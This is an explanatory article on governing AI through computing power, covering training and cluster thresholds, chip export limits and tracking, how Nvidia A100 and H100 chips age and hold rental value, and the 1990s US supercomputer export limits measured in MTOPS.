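# Hardware obsolescence and the governance of AI computing power: thresholds, export controls and chip tracking

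## How governments use computing power to oversee AI, and how chips age

Compute governance is the attempt to oversee artificial intelligence through the computing power ("compute") that it needs. Developers make a modern AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process a very large body of data, often for months. Governments have found the chips easier to control than the models. They have attached legal duties to models trained with more than a given amount of computation, restricted exports of the fastest chips, and considered ways to check where chips end up.

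The processors are AI chips, or accelerators, designed for AI calculations. The best known are made by Nvidia, an American company, which releases them in families, or generations, and now brings out a new or improved family about once a year. Older chips keep working, and their owners use them for lighter work, rent them out or sell them. A rule about chips therefore has to deal with chips of very different ages, and its drafters usually set its thresholds when one particular chip is the best on the market.

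### Why chips, and the four tools

Chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why chips are a good place to intervene. First, outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Second, a seller can refuse to supply chips to a buyer. Third, computing power comes in units that people can measure and report. Fourth, a small number of firms dominate the design of advanced chips, their manufacture and the lithography machines that print the circuits. The paper also lists hardware progress among the weaknesses of the approach and advises governments to review periodically which technologies they control.

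Governments have four main tools. One is the training threshold, an amount of computation above which legal duties, such as testing and reporting, apply to a model or its developer. The European Union has one at 10^25 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, argues for training thresholds because developers can estimate the computation before training starts, and because universities and small companies fall far below the threshold. The article treats the threshold as a first filter, since computation is only a rough guide to danger, and calls for a mechanism to update it.

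A cluster threshold is a computing speed, or a number of chips of a given kind, above which the owner or operator of a group of linked chips has duties. It applies whatever the chips are computing. A 2023 US executive order, which a later order revoked in January 2025, set both a cluster threshold and a training threshold.

Chip performance limits apply to individual chips. If a design exceeds the limit, the exporter needs a licence to send it to certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US limits.

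Tracking means finding out who has which chips and where. Its methods include chip registries, cloud companies' customer records, and location verification, which is a technical or physical check that a chip is where its owner or exporter says it is. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates cloud companies' billing records as usable today. A tamper-resistant meter on the chip, which would count its operations, is much further off. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years before enough chips would have it. The second delay is due to the age of the hardware, since a chip that Nvidia sold before the meter existed will not have one. For now, Ansari notes, the EU and US thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves.

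### Amounts and speeds

The first two tools use units that look almost the same. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, and a count of FLOP gives the total computation that went into a model. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or cluster. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, and in that comparison FLOP/s is the car's speed.

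Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 chips, and the chips average 40% of their top speed because they lose time waiting for data and for one another. The run takes about 93 days on Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020 and performs up to 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It takes 29 days on the H100 of 2022 and about a week on the Rubin chip of 2026.

All three runs reach the same total, so a training threshold covers either all of them or none. A cluster threshold can separate them because it depends on top speed. The three clusters have top speeds of about 3 × 10^18, 10^19 and 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so a threshold of 2 × 10^19 would cover only the Rubin cluster. Faster hardware makes both kinds of threshold easier to cross, since reaching a given total takes less time and reaching a given speed takes fewer chips. Older hardware can still reach any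 total if its owner has enough of it or runs it for long enough.

### Nvidia's generations

The table has one row for each generation of Nvidia's main data-centre chip since 2017, plus the H200, which has the same computing speed as the H100 but faster memory. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its own memory, often matters more than arithmetic speed during inference, when a finished model is answering users.

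| Chip (generation) | Release year | Dense 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Power, watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (Volta) | 2017 | 125 | 0.9 | 300 |
| A100, 80 GB (Ampere) | 2020 | 312 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 (Hopper) | 2022 | 989 | 3.35 | 700 |
| H200 (Hopper) | 2024 | 989 | 4.8 | 700 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | about 2,500 | about 8 | up to 1,200 |
| Rubin (Rubin) | 2026 | 4,000 | 19.2 | about 1,800 |

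The V100 and A100 rows use Nvidia's datasheets (Nvidia 2019, 2021). "Dense" means the chip does all of the arithmetic. Nvidia advertises twice the H100 speed shown in the table, but the chip reaches that speed only with "sparse" models, where it can skip some of the zeros.

Two rows are less certain than the rest. The B200's speed and bandwidth are calculated from a comparison by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, which put Rubin at about 1.6 times the 16-bit speed and 2.8 times the bandwidth of the GB200, the version of the B200 that comes on a board with an Nvidia central processor. Rubin's power figure comes from an Nvidia datasheet, which assumed it for a benchmark of a four-chip system in June 2026, and the figure for a full rack may differ. The same datasheet gave a preliminary bandwidth of 22 TB/s, which Nvidia's product page has since lowered to 19.2 TB/s.

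Nvidia released the A100 three years after the V100, and the H100 two years after the A100. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported from Nvidia's annual conference that the company now intends to update its family of AI chips every year and introduce a new architecture every couple of years. In the year between Blackwell and Rubin, for example, it released the B300, an improved Blackwell.

A release is also more gradual than the table suggests. Nvidia (2026) announced at the end of May that Rubin systems were ramping into full production and would start shipping in the autumn, and on 17 November it reported that they had shipped. Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). That was less than a fifth of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia took from data centres in those three months, most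 of which came from products already on the market.

### Scores for single chips

Export officials need one number to rate each chip, but they can't use raw speed because it depends on the precision of the numbers the chip works with. A 16-bit number takes up 16 binary digits. Chips process 8-bit and 4-bit numbers much faster, with some loss of accuracy, and developers have learned to do more and more of their work with these shorter numbers.

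Total processing performance (TPP) is the US answer. It multiplies a chip's dense speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers, and takes the precision that gives the highest score:

TPP = (trillions of operations per second) × (bit length)

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations, using whichever bit length gives the highest result. The A100's TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H100's is about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits, because it runs twice as fast at 8 bits. Rubin scores 4,000 × 16 = 64,000 at 16 bits, but Nvidia lists its 8-bit speed as 17,500 trillion operations per second, which raises its TPP to 140,000. Rubin therefore has almost nine times the TPP of an H100, although it is only four times as fast at 16 bits. TPP also leaves out memory, so the H200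 and the H100 have the same score even though the H200 moves data 43% faster.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, as the export rules define that area. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19. The rules use this second score to catch small chips that each fall below a TPP limit but that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

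The H100-equivalent expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same total computing speed. For example, 1,000 A100s are about 315 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision. The count also depends on the precision used. Nvidia describes a planned national AI site in Japan with 27,500 Rubin chips, which is roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits but 243,000 at 8 bits. Such figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the precision behind them.

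### Four ways a chip grows old

People call a chip obsolete in at least four senses, and years can separate them.

The simplest way for a chip to become outdated is for a faster one to come out. An H100 performs as many operations per second in December 2026 as it did when it was new, but it now ranks lower against other chips. Release dates are public and easy to plan around, which may be why policy discussions so often treat them as the moment of obsolescence.

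Later, developers stop using the chip for their largest models. A chip's frontier lifespan runs from its release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranks in the top ten by training computation. The arrival of faster chips is only part of the reason this lifespan ends. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, while the 16-bit speeds in the table grew by only about half each year. Developers made up most of the difference with more chips, longer training runs and lower precision. A developer filling a new building with tens of thousands of chips has good reason to buy the latest kind.

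A chip that is no longer at the frontier can still train smaller models, adapt existing ones and serve users. It can also do more than it could when new, because software improves. The same article cites research that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the computing power used for training about every nine months. At that pace, a month of training on a set of A100s would achieve as much after three years as sixteen months on the same chips would have at the start. Drafters who assume that old chips can train only old models overlook these software gains.

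The third kind of ageing is economic. A chip's economic life lasts as long as running it earns more than its power, cooling and space cost. The electricity alone is cheap. An A100 running at full power for a year uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which costs $350 at ten cents each, so earning four cents an hour covers it. Old chips seem more likely to be replaced where power connections are scarce and a newer chip could do more computing with the same power.

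How much more is hard to pin down. By the table's figures, Rubin does 2.8 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as the A100, and hardly more than the B200. Nvidia advertises up to ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per megawatt as the GB200. That is a seller's figure for one model under chosen conditions, but part of the difference from the table is real, since Rubin gains most from low-precision arithmetic and faster memory. An old chip may therefore still be good for some jobs when it is hopeless for others. Where electricity is cheap, or where export controls keep newer chips out, an owner may also run it profitably for years after American data centres have retired the same model.

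Finally, chips break. A chip leaves the installed base (all the chips that manufacturers have sold and that can still work) only when it fails or is scrapped. This is the kind of ageing that matters for estimating how much computing power exists in the world or in one country, and the release date of the newest chip is a poor guide to it.

Each of the four tools depends on some expectation about how chips age, though lawmakers rarely state it. A fixed training threshold will cover more and more developers as new chips make the same amount of computation cheaper, unless someone raises it. A limit on chip exports works only if the chips below the limit fall behind in a way that matters. A tracking system that starts with new chips leaves older ones untracked until they fail or cost more to run than they earn. Assessing each rule, from the supercomputer limits of the 1990s to the chip controls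 of 2026, therefore means comparing the kind of ageing its drafters expected with the kind that occurred.

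## How long the A100 and H100 have stayed useful

The A100 has been on sale since 2020 and the H100 since 2022, long enough to check some of the predictions about them. Developers have stopped using the A100 for their largest models and are probably close to doing the same with the H100. Most chips of both kinds still seem to work, though, and the price of renting an H100 rose in 2026.

### Time at the frontier

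Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI models and chips, has measured the frontier lifespans of AI chips. Its researchers matched each top-ten model to the chip its developer used.

The researchers counted a chip as no longer in use for frontier models once seven months passed without a new frontier model using it. They chose seven months because, among recent chips, 95% of the gaps between one frontier model and the next on the same chip were no longer than that.

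The data cover 149 frontier models and 14 chip designs. Five designs from the V100 onwards had left the frontier, with a median lifespan there of 3.9 years and a range from 2.3 to 4.5. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years, in a period when developers used many more kinds of chip. A chip released in 2020 that lasted the median 3.9 years would have stayed at the frontier until 2024, so a drafter who treated the H100's release as the end of the older chip would have been about two years early.

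Of the 14 chip designs, 12 were no longer in use, including the A100. The H100 was very likely one of the two still in use. It came out in September 2022, so its lifespan would have ended in the summer of 2026 if it matched the median, and would end in the spring of 2027 if it matched the longest on record.

The sample has only five chips, so the median is the lifespan of the third when ranked by lifespan. Leaving out chips still in use probably lowers the median, since long-lived chips are more likely to still be in use. Measuring up to a model's publication raises it slightly, because developers finish training weeks or months earlier. Epoch AI also could not identify the hardware used to train nine frontier models that might have changed the result.

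The larger limit is that the measure ignores models outside the top ten. In a wider set of notable models, one chip was still training new models 6.5 years after its release. The median in that set was lower, at 2.1 years, because the set includes chips that few developers used. None of these figures includes inference, which is what owners use most chips for once they are no longer used to train frontier models. A regulator could use the four-year figure to judge which chips the next record-sized model will need, but it is a poor guide to how long a chip remains worth counting.

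### Faults and dead chips

The best public figures on H100 failures come from Meta's training of Llama 3, a large language model, in 2024. Shilov reported in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* that Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s and published a log covering 54 days. Faults in the chips or the links between them interrupted the run 148 times during those days, and faults in the chips' memory interrupted it another 72 times. At that pace there would be about 1,490 such faults a year, or one for every eleven chips, which is the annual failure rate of roughly 9% that Shilov calculated.

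A chip can still be usable after a fault. The chips in a training run work in step, so an error on one stops all the others. Some of the 148 faults were in NVLink, the connection between chips, which a technician can often fix without scrapping the chip. Other errors go away after a restart. Failure also looks more common than it is because the run used so many chips. An average chip would go eleven years between faults, but with 16,384 chips, a fault stopped the run about every six hours.

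The 9% figure therefore probably overestimates how many chips were lost for good. It may still be too low for older chips, because 54 days is too short to see the effects of several years of heat, and Shilov expects more failures after the first year. Even so, if 9% of the remaining chips failed permanently each year, three quarters would still be working after three years.

That is hard to reconcile with the same article's headline, which claims that data-centre chips last one to three years. The claim came from an anonymous person described as a principal AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company, who said that a chip in use 60% to 70% of the time would survive one or two years, and three at most. Shilov could not verify the person's identity, but thought the claim had merit because a chip that gives off 700 watts is under real physical stress.

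Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the quotation to a social media post by an anonymous investor. The quotation seems to come from a service that pays industry insiders by the hour to answer investors' questions, which rewards them for sounding certain. Goedecke thought that someone who knew Google's actual failure rate would have given it.

Companies that run old chips, however, report long useful lives. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, and Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, at full use. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports the same claim about Google's chips from the investment research firm Alpine Macro, which may well be repeating Google's statement. Neither Amazon nor Google gave a survival rate, and both have an interest in long chip lives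 because they spread the cost of their servers over six years. Goedecke notes that Amazon may also have unused A100s to replace the ones that break.

The measured survival rates are for older hardware. Titan, a US supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, had thousands of Nvidia chips in stacked cages, with cold air blown in from below. In the bottom cage, the coolest, more than 95% of the chips were still working after three years. After six years, more than 90% of the chips nearest the air supply were still working, compared with a little over 60% of those at the top of the same cage. Titan's record shows that Nvidia chips can survive years of heavy use, but it doesn't establish how long an H100 will last, because cooling made a large difference in Titan and an H100 gives off much more heat than Titan's chips did.

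A100s are still easy to rent, which also suggests that they can last longer than three years. Goedecke writes that Nvidia stopped making the A100 in 2024, so if three years were the limit, every A100 made from 2020 to 2022 would have failed by the end of 2025 and the rest would be failing now.

### The dispute over accounting lives

A company that buys a chip spreads the expense over the years it expects to use the chip, which accountants call depreciation. The longer the expected life, the smaller the expense each year and the higher the profit. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, estimated in 2024 that it cost at least $50,000 to buy an H100 and install it in a data centre. That is 95 cents for every hour of the chip's life if spread over six years, or $1.90 if spread over three.

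Amazon extended the depreciation period for its servers from three years to four in 2020, and by 2023 or 2024 Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all moved to six, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Among the "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, CoreWeave used six years, Lambda five and Nebius four. The big clouds adopted the six-year standard before most of the AI building boom, for general-purpose servers whose improvement had been slowing. They then applied it to AI chips, although Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year.

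In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called stretching depreciation over more years "one of the most common frauds in the modern era". He estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, made a fuller argument the next month in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. Nvidia had answered critics by saying that owners can sell chips that are too slow for training, or move them to inference or scientific computing. Kshirsagar accepted this reasoning but doubted there would be enough buyers. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year, and the market for used chips was a small fraction of that. Buyers would also need power, cooling and skilled staff, so most would be the same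 companies that were trying to sell. And each new generation would lower the price of older chips before the market had absorbed them.

Kshirsagar cited the fall in the H100's rent from more than $8 an hour to about $2.50. On 17 December 2025, Silicon Data, which tracks rental prices, put the H100 at $2.10 an hour and the A100 at $1.35. Kshirsagar argued that if old chips held their value, the H100 should rent for much more than the A100, which is much slower and had cost about a third as much. He concluded that both rents had fallen to little more than the cost of running the chips.

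The defenders mostly described what old chips could do. SiliconANGLE proposed that a chip spend two years on training, two on serving users in real time, and two on less urgent work. It expected the industry to settle on five years. It also disclosed that many of the companies it covers sponsor it. Alpine Macro pointed out that better software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as at launch, and that for inference a buyer can often make up for slower chips by using more of them. It also counted on demand from China.

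The two sides disagreed about whether a chip will earn back its purchase price. How long it stays worth running is a separate question, because by then the owner has already paid for it. Kshirsagar expected old chips to find buyers, but at prices too low to justify the values in the owners' accounts. If he is right, investors will lose money, and the chips will become cheaper and spread to more owners. That may be harder to handle than the outcome Nvidia predicts for a government that wants to know how much computing power exists and who has it.

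### What happened to rents

Rents for the H100 fell for two years and then recovered. The table uses prices from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The contract column shows the middle half of one-year rental prices, and the composite combines prices from many kinds of seller, with extra weight on the largest clouds.

| Period | One-year contract, dollars per H100 per hour | Composite index, dollars per H100 per hour |
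|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | 6.62 |
| April–June 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 4.77 |
| October–December 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 3.91 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.80 |

Burry and Kshirsagar wrote at almost exactly the time when rental prices were lowest. By March 2026 the typical one-year contract price had risen by almost 40%, from $1.70 to $2.35, returning to about its level in spring 2024. The composite hardly moved, probably in part because companies that rent out chips by the hour seldom change their prices and run out of chips instead. The index page lists hourly H100 rentals as sold out from February to April.

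SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives several causes. Demand for inference jumped as people began using AI agents and generating images and video. Memory prices soared, which made new servers so expensive that some companies delayed or cancelled their orders. AI developers renewed their leases on old chips, some at the rates agreed two or three years before, so few H100s came back to the market. SemiAnalysis also found that the H100 still gave the best value for some training work. The firm sells rental data and helps arrange rentals, so it gains from interest in this market, but other price series moved the same way.

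Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, put the rental price of an H100 at $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier, according to the Korean news story *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips were apparently turning to the H100. Reported prices vary widely by source, so a trend is only reliable within a single series. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026).

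There is less evidence about the A100. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* groups it with other chips from 2020 to 2023, and the median advertised price for that group rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. The median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These figures are rough because the mix of chips on offer changes from month to month, but they suggest that the recovery reached chips of the A100's age but not older ones.

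The prices also cast doubt on Kshirsagar's reading of the narrow gap between the A100 and the H100. In the Silicon Data figures, the A100 rented for 64% of the H100's price, and it has 60% of the H100's memory bandwidth but only 32% of its 16-bit speed. In Ornn's September prices, the H100 rented for 72% of the H200's price, and it has 70% of the H200's bandwidth but the same arithmetic speed. Two comparisons are weak evidence, but they suggest that customers may be paying mainly for memory, as one would expect if they use these chips for inference. If so, old chips would lose value more slowly than their arithmetic speed suggests.

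The owners' accounts also looked better by the spring. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* cites an estimate by the analyst Azeem Azhar that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation. It also reports that the H100 had kept nearly 80% of its original value. The $4 billion margin is thin, since revenue must also cover power and staff, and it depends on the disputed assumption about how long chips last. If the $21 billion assumes six-year lives, four-year lives would raise it to about $31 billion, which is more than the revenue.

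Then, in late November, the market began to cool. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply over the preceding weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX, which rents out chips from its data centres, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, some 23% below the market rate. The article also reports that on Ornn's index the B300's price had fallen 24% since mid-October and the H200's had fallen 16% since early November. In early December, brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they didn't need (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

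So far this looks more like the end of a spike than a collapse in the value of old chips. The B300, the newest chip in Ornn's figures, fell the most. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that rents for the H100 and H200 rose in the week to 28 November while the B300's fell. Still, there are reasons to expect lower rents. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that the price of AI output has plunged this year while chip rents have risen, which squeezes the companies that pay those rents. A new US rule that limits Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres may also send some of that capacity back to the American market.

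Kshirsagar's point about chip numbers may prove right for later chips. Nvidia now earns almost as much data-centre revenue in three months as it did in a year when he wrote. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that manufacturers will ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 10.1 million in 2025. The A100 and H100 aged while buyers wanted far more computing power than they could get. There were also few of them compared with the chips that followed, so Blackwell chips will need many more second users.

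### When an A100 stops being worth running

An A100's owner pays for more than the four cents an hour of electricity that the chip itself uses. Suppose the chip draws one kilowatt, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling, and that space, staff and repairs cost another 30 cents an hour. These are round assumptions, and real costs vary widely. On these assumptions, the break-even rent per hour is the price of one kilowatt-hour of electricity plus 30 cents, divided by the share of hours the chip is rented.

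| Electricity price per kilowatt-hour | Break-even rent, always rented | Break-even rent, rented 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $0.35 | $0.58 |
| 10 cents | $0.40 | $0.67 |
| 20 cents | $0.50 | $0.83 |
| 50 cents | $0.80 | $1.33 |

At the December 2025 rent of $1.35 an hour, an owner who rented out an A100 60% of the time would have saved money by switching it off only if electricity cost more than about 51 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times what large data centres usually pay. Kshirsagar's claim that the rent barely covered running costs would require costs other than electricity of about $1.25 an hour, or nearly $11,000 a year. That seems too much for a chip that sold for a third of the price of an H100. Electricity prices are therefore unlikely to make owners retire the A100 in normal conditions.

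A power shortage is a greater threat to older chips, because every A100 then takes up power that a newer chip could use. Princeton CITP's article makes this argument and cites a Silicon Data figure that Blackwell chips are about 25 times as efficient. That figure must refer to particular kinds of work, because at 16-bit precision a B200 does only about one and a half times as much arithmetic per watt as an H100.

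Comparing what each would earn is simpler. Under the assumption above, a megawatt runs about 1,000 A100s, which bring in $11.8 million a year at $1.35 an hour each if they are always rented. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collected the equivalent figures for new chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the cost of building at about $50 million per megawatt. CoreWeave earns about $40 million per megawatt a year on contracts of three to six months, but five-year contracts elsewhere bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million.

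An owner who already has the building needs only new servers, which make up 50% to 70% of the cost of a data centre by Goedecke's estimate, or about $6 million a year over five years. Running costs are similar either way, so they roughly cancel out. At the short-term price, new chips would net $34 million a year, and the A100 would have to rent for about $3.90 an hour to compete. Under the best of the five-year contracts, it would have to rent for only $1.45, close to what it earned, and under the worst, 42 cents. A shortage of power can therefore raise the A100's break-even rent almost tenfold or hardly at all, depending on how long the owner expects high prices for new chips to last. SpaceX's price cuts in November are a reason not to count on high prices for five years.

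The comparison also assumes that the owner can buy the new chips. SemiAnalysis reported that by March 2026 customers had booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September. Removing A100s would then have left racks empty, so an A100 was again worth keeping if its revenue covered the running costs in the table. The shortage also raised what owners could earn from old chips. An owner cut off from newer chips by export controls has the same reason to keep an A100 running as long as it brings in 40 to 70 cents an hour, or until it breaks.

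## US export limits on supercomputers in the 1990s

The United States limited exports by computing speed long before it restricted AI chips. In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell computers above a set speed to China, Russia or India, and ordinary computers kept reaching that speed. Presidents changed the limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising it almost a thousandfold, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits the US government for Congress and reviewed several of these increases.

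### The unit and the country tiers

Officials scored each computer in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. CoCom, the Western allies' committee on exports to the communist bloc, adopted the formula for this score in 1990. The score was roughly the number of floating-point operations a computer could do each second, in millions, adjusted for other kinds of arithmetic and for the length of the numbers (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, *Building on the Basics*, 1995). Officials calculated it from the machine's design, not from its speed on real programs. TPP, today's score for AI chips, works the same way. The highest limit of the period, 190,000 MTOPS, equals 190 billion operations per second. One A100 chip performs 312 trillion, though on 16-bit numbers, for which the MTOPS formula gave less credit.

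In 1991, the United States and Japan agreed on the first limit in these units, 195 MTOPS. Makers of workstations, powerful desktop machines for engineers, soon found that the rules classed their products as supercomputers. The US government raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in February 1994.

In 1996 the United States replaced its single limit with limits that depended on the buyer's country. The Bureau of Export Administration (renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002) sorted every country into four tiers in its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). Buyers in tier 1, which included Western Europe, Japan and Australia, could have computers of any speed. Exporters needed a licence to sell anything above 10,000 MTOPS to tier 2, which included South Korea and much of Latin America. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel,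 and its limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

### The limits for tier 3

Most of the argument was about tier 3. The table lists the tier 3 limits from the rules the Bureau of Export Administration published in the Federal Register.

| In force from | Limit for civilian buyers, MTOPS | Limit for military buyers, MTOPS |
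|---|---|---|
| 22 January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000 |
| 23 January 2000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500 |
| 14 August 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| 13 October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 3 March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in six years, and most of that increase came in the last two. Officials had set separate limits because they judged that buyers could get or assemble a four-processor machine more easily than an eight-processor one. By October 2000, they thought that better processors, circuit boards and operating systems had removed this difference. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) therefore set one limit for everybody, two months after the military limit had reached 12,500.

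### Why the limits kept rising

The main pressure on the limits came from processors that manufacturers sold by the tens of thousands a month. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). One of these exceeded the 1996 limit for military buyers, and a machine with two would have roughly matched the limit for civilians. The industry expected a 6,100 MTOPS processor that autumn and widely available eight-processor machines at 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001. The government set the new limit at 28,000 MTOPS, just above the eight-processor machines.

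The best-known case is Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer released in 1999. People bought it for editing photographs, but it fell under an export limit meant for supercomputers. Apple advertised it as a supercomputer that the US government barred from more than 50 countries. That overstated the rule, since Apple could have sold one to a civilian buyer in China after notifying the Commerce Department.

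Buyers could also link slower machines into a cluster. A technical committee advising the Commerce Department reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy. The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 was then 7,000 MTOPS. In theory, a buyer could have reached 70,000 MTOPS with 35 computers at the military limit of 2,000, none of which would have needed a licence. GAO's report includes a photograph of such a cluster at a research centre in India. It also quotes a warning from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

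A cluster was harder to use than a single computer with the same MTOPS score. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, but that running one was harder. Without a manufacturer's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. The score also reflected little of such differences because it left out memory speed and the connections between processors. By 1997, experts had found that computers' real performance differed by a factor of two from what their scores implied.

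### Notice to Congress

Under the looser limits of 1996, exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer in tier 3 was civilian or military, and 17 American computers ended up at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) recounts that an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million. Congress responded to worries about such sales in the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, which became law in November 1997.

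The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3. If the Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. To raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, the president had to send Congress a report and wait 180 days. The report had to establish whether other countries sold comparable computers, list every important military use of such computers, and assess how those uses would affect US security.

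The delay kept limits in force after officials had judged them too low. In *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), the Bureau of Export Administration declared computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS uncontrollable because they were widely available. The limit for civilian buyers rose that day, but the notice level and the limit for military buyers stayed at 2,000 for almost six more months. The notice level was due to rise to 28,000 on 26 February 2001, but by then the Bureau of Export Administration (2001) had raised the licence limit to 85,000.

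Still, the act explains only part of the lag. Officials had designed the 1996 rule to last 18 to 24 months, but three and a half years passed before the next increase. The 180-day waiting period started only when the president proposed a change, in July 1999. The administration then promised a review every six months. By 2001 the waiting period had fallen to 60 days, and the increases became more frequent and much larger.

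Adjusting the limits automatically might have avoided some of this. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them to computer performance, but the government kept using fixed numbers.

### A test for where to set a limit

*Building on the Basics*, which the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned, offered a way to choose the threshold. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart began from three conditions: some problem important to national security must require a fast computer, a country of concern must be able to work on that problem, and the government must be able to control the computer. They used these conditions to set a lower and an upper bound for the threshold.

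The lower bound is the fastest computer that a country of concern can get despite export controls, either by building it or by buying it through channels no government can police. Goodman and colleagues judged this by a machine's speed, size, price, ease of upgrading, sales channels and number sold. They allowed about two years from a model's release for its market to mature. After that, the first owners start replacing their machines and the manufacturer may no longer know where the old ones go, so the lower bound depended partly on second-hand computers.

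The upper bound is the lowest performance that any important military use requires, counting only uses that require more than the lower bound. A limit above the upper bound would allow exports of computers the policy is meant to withhold, and a limit below the lower bound would burden exporters without stopping anyone. A defensible limit must therefore lie between the two bounds. If the lower bound exceeds what every important use requires, no defensible limit exists.

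In mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found that one group of military research uses started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational uses, such as battlefield surveillance and cruise missile defence, started at about 10,000. The civilian limit of 7,000 met their test. The military limit of 2,000 was well below the lower bound, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it.

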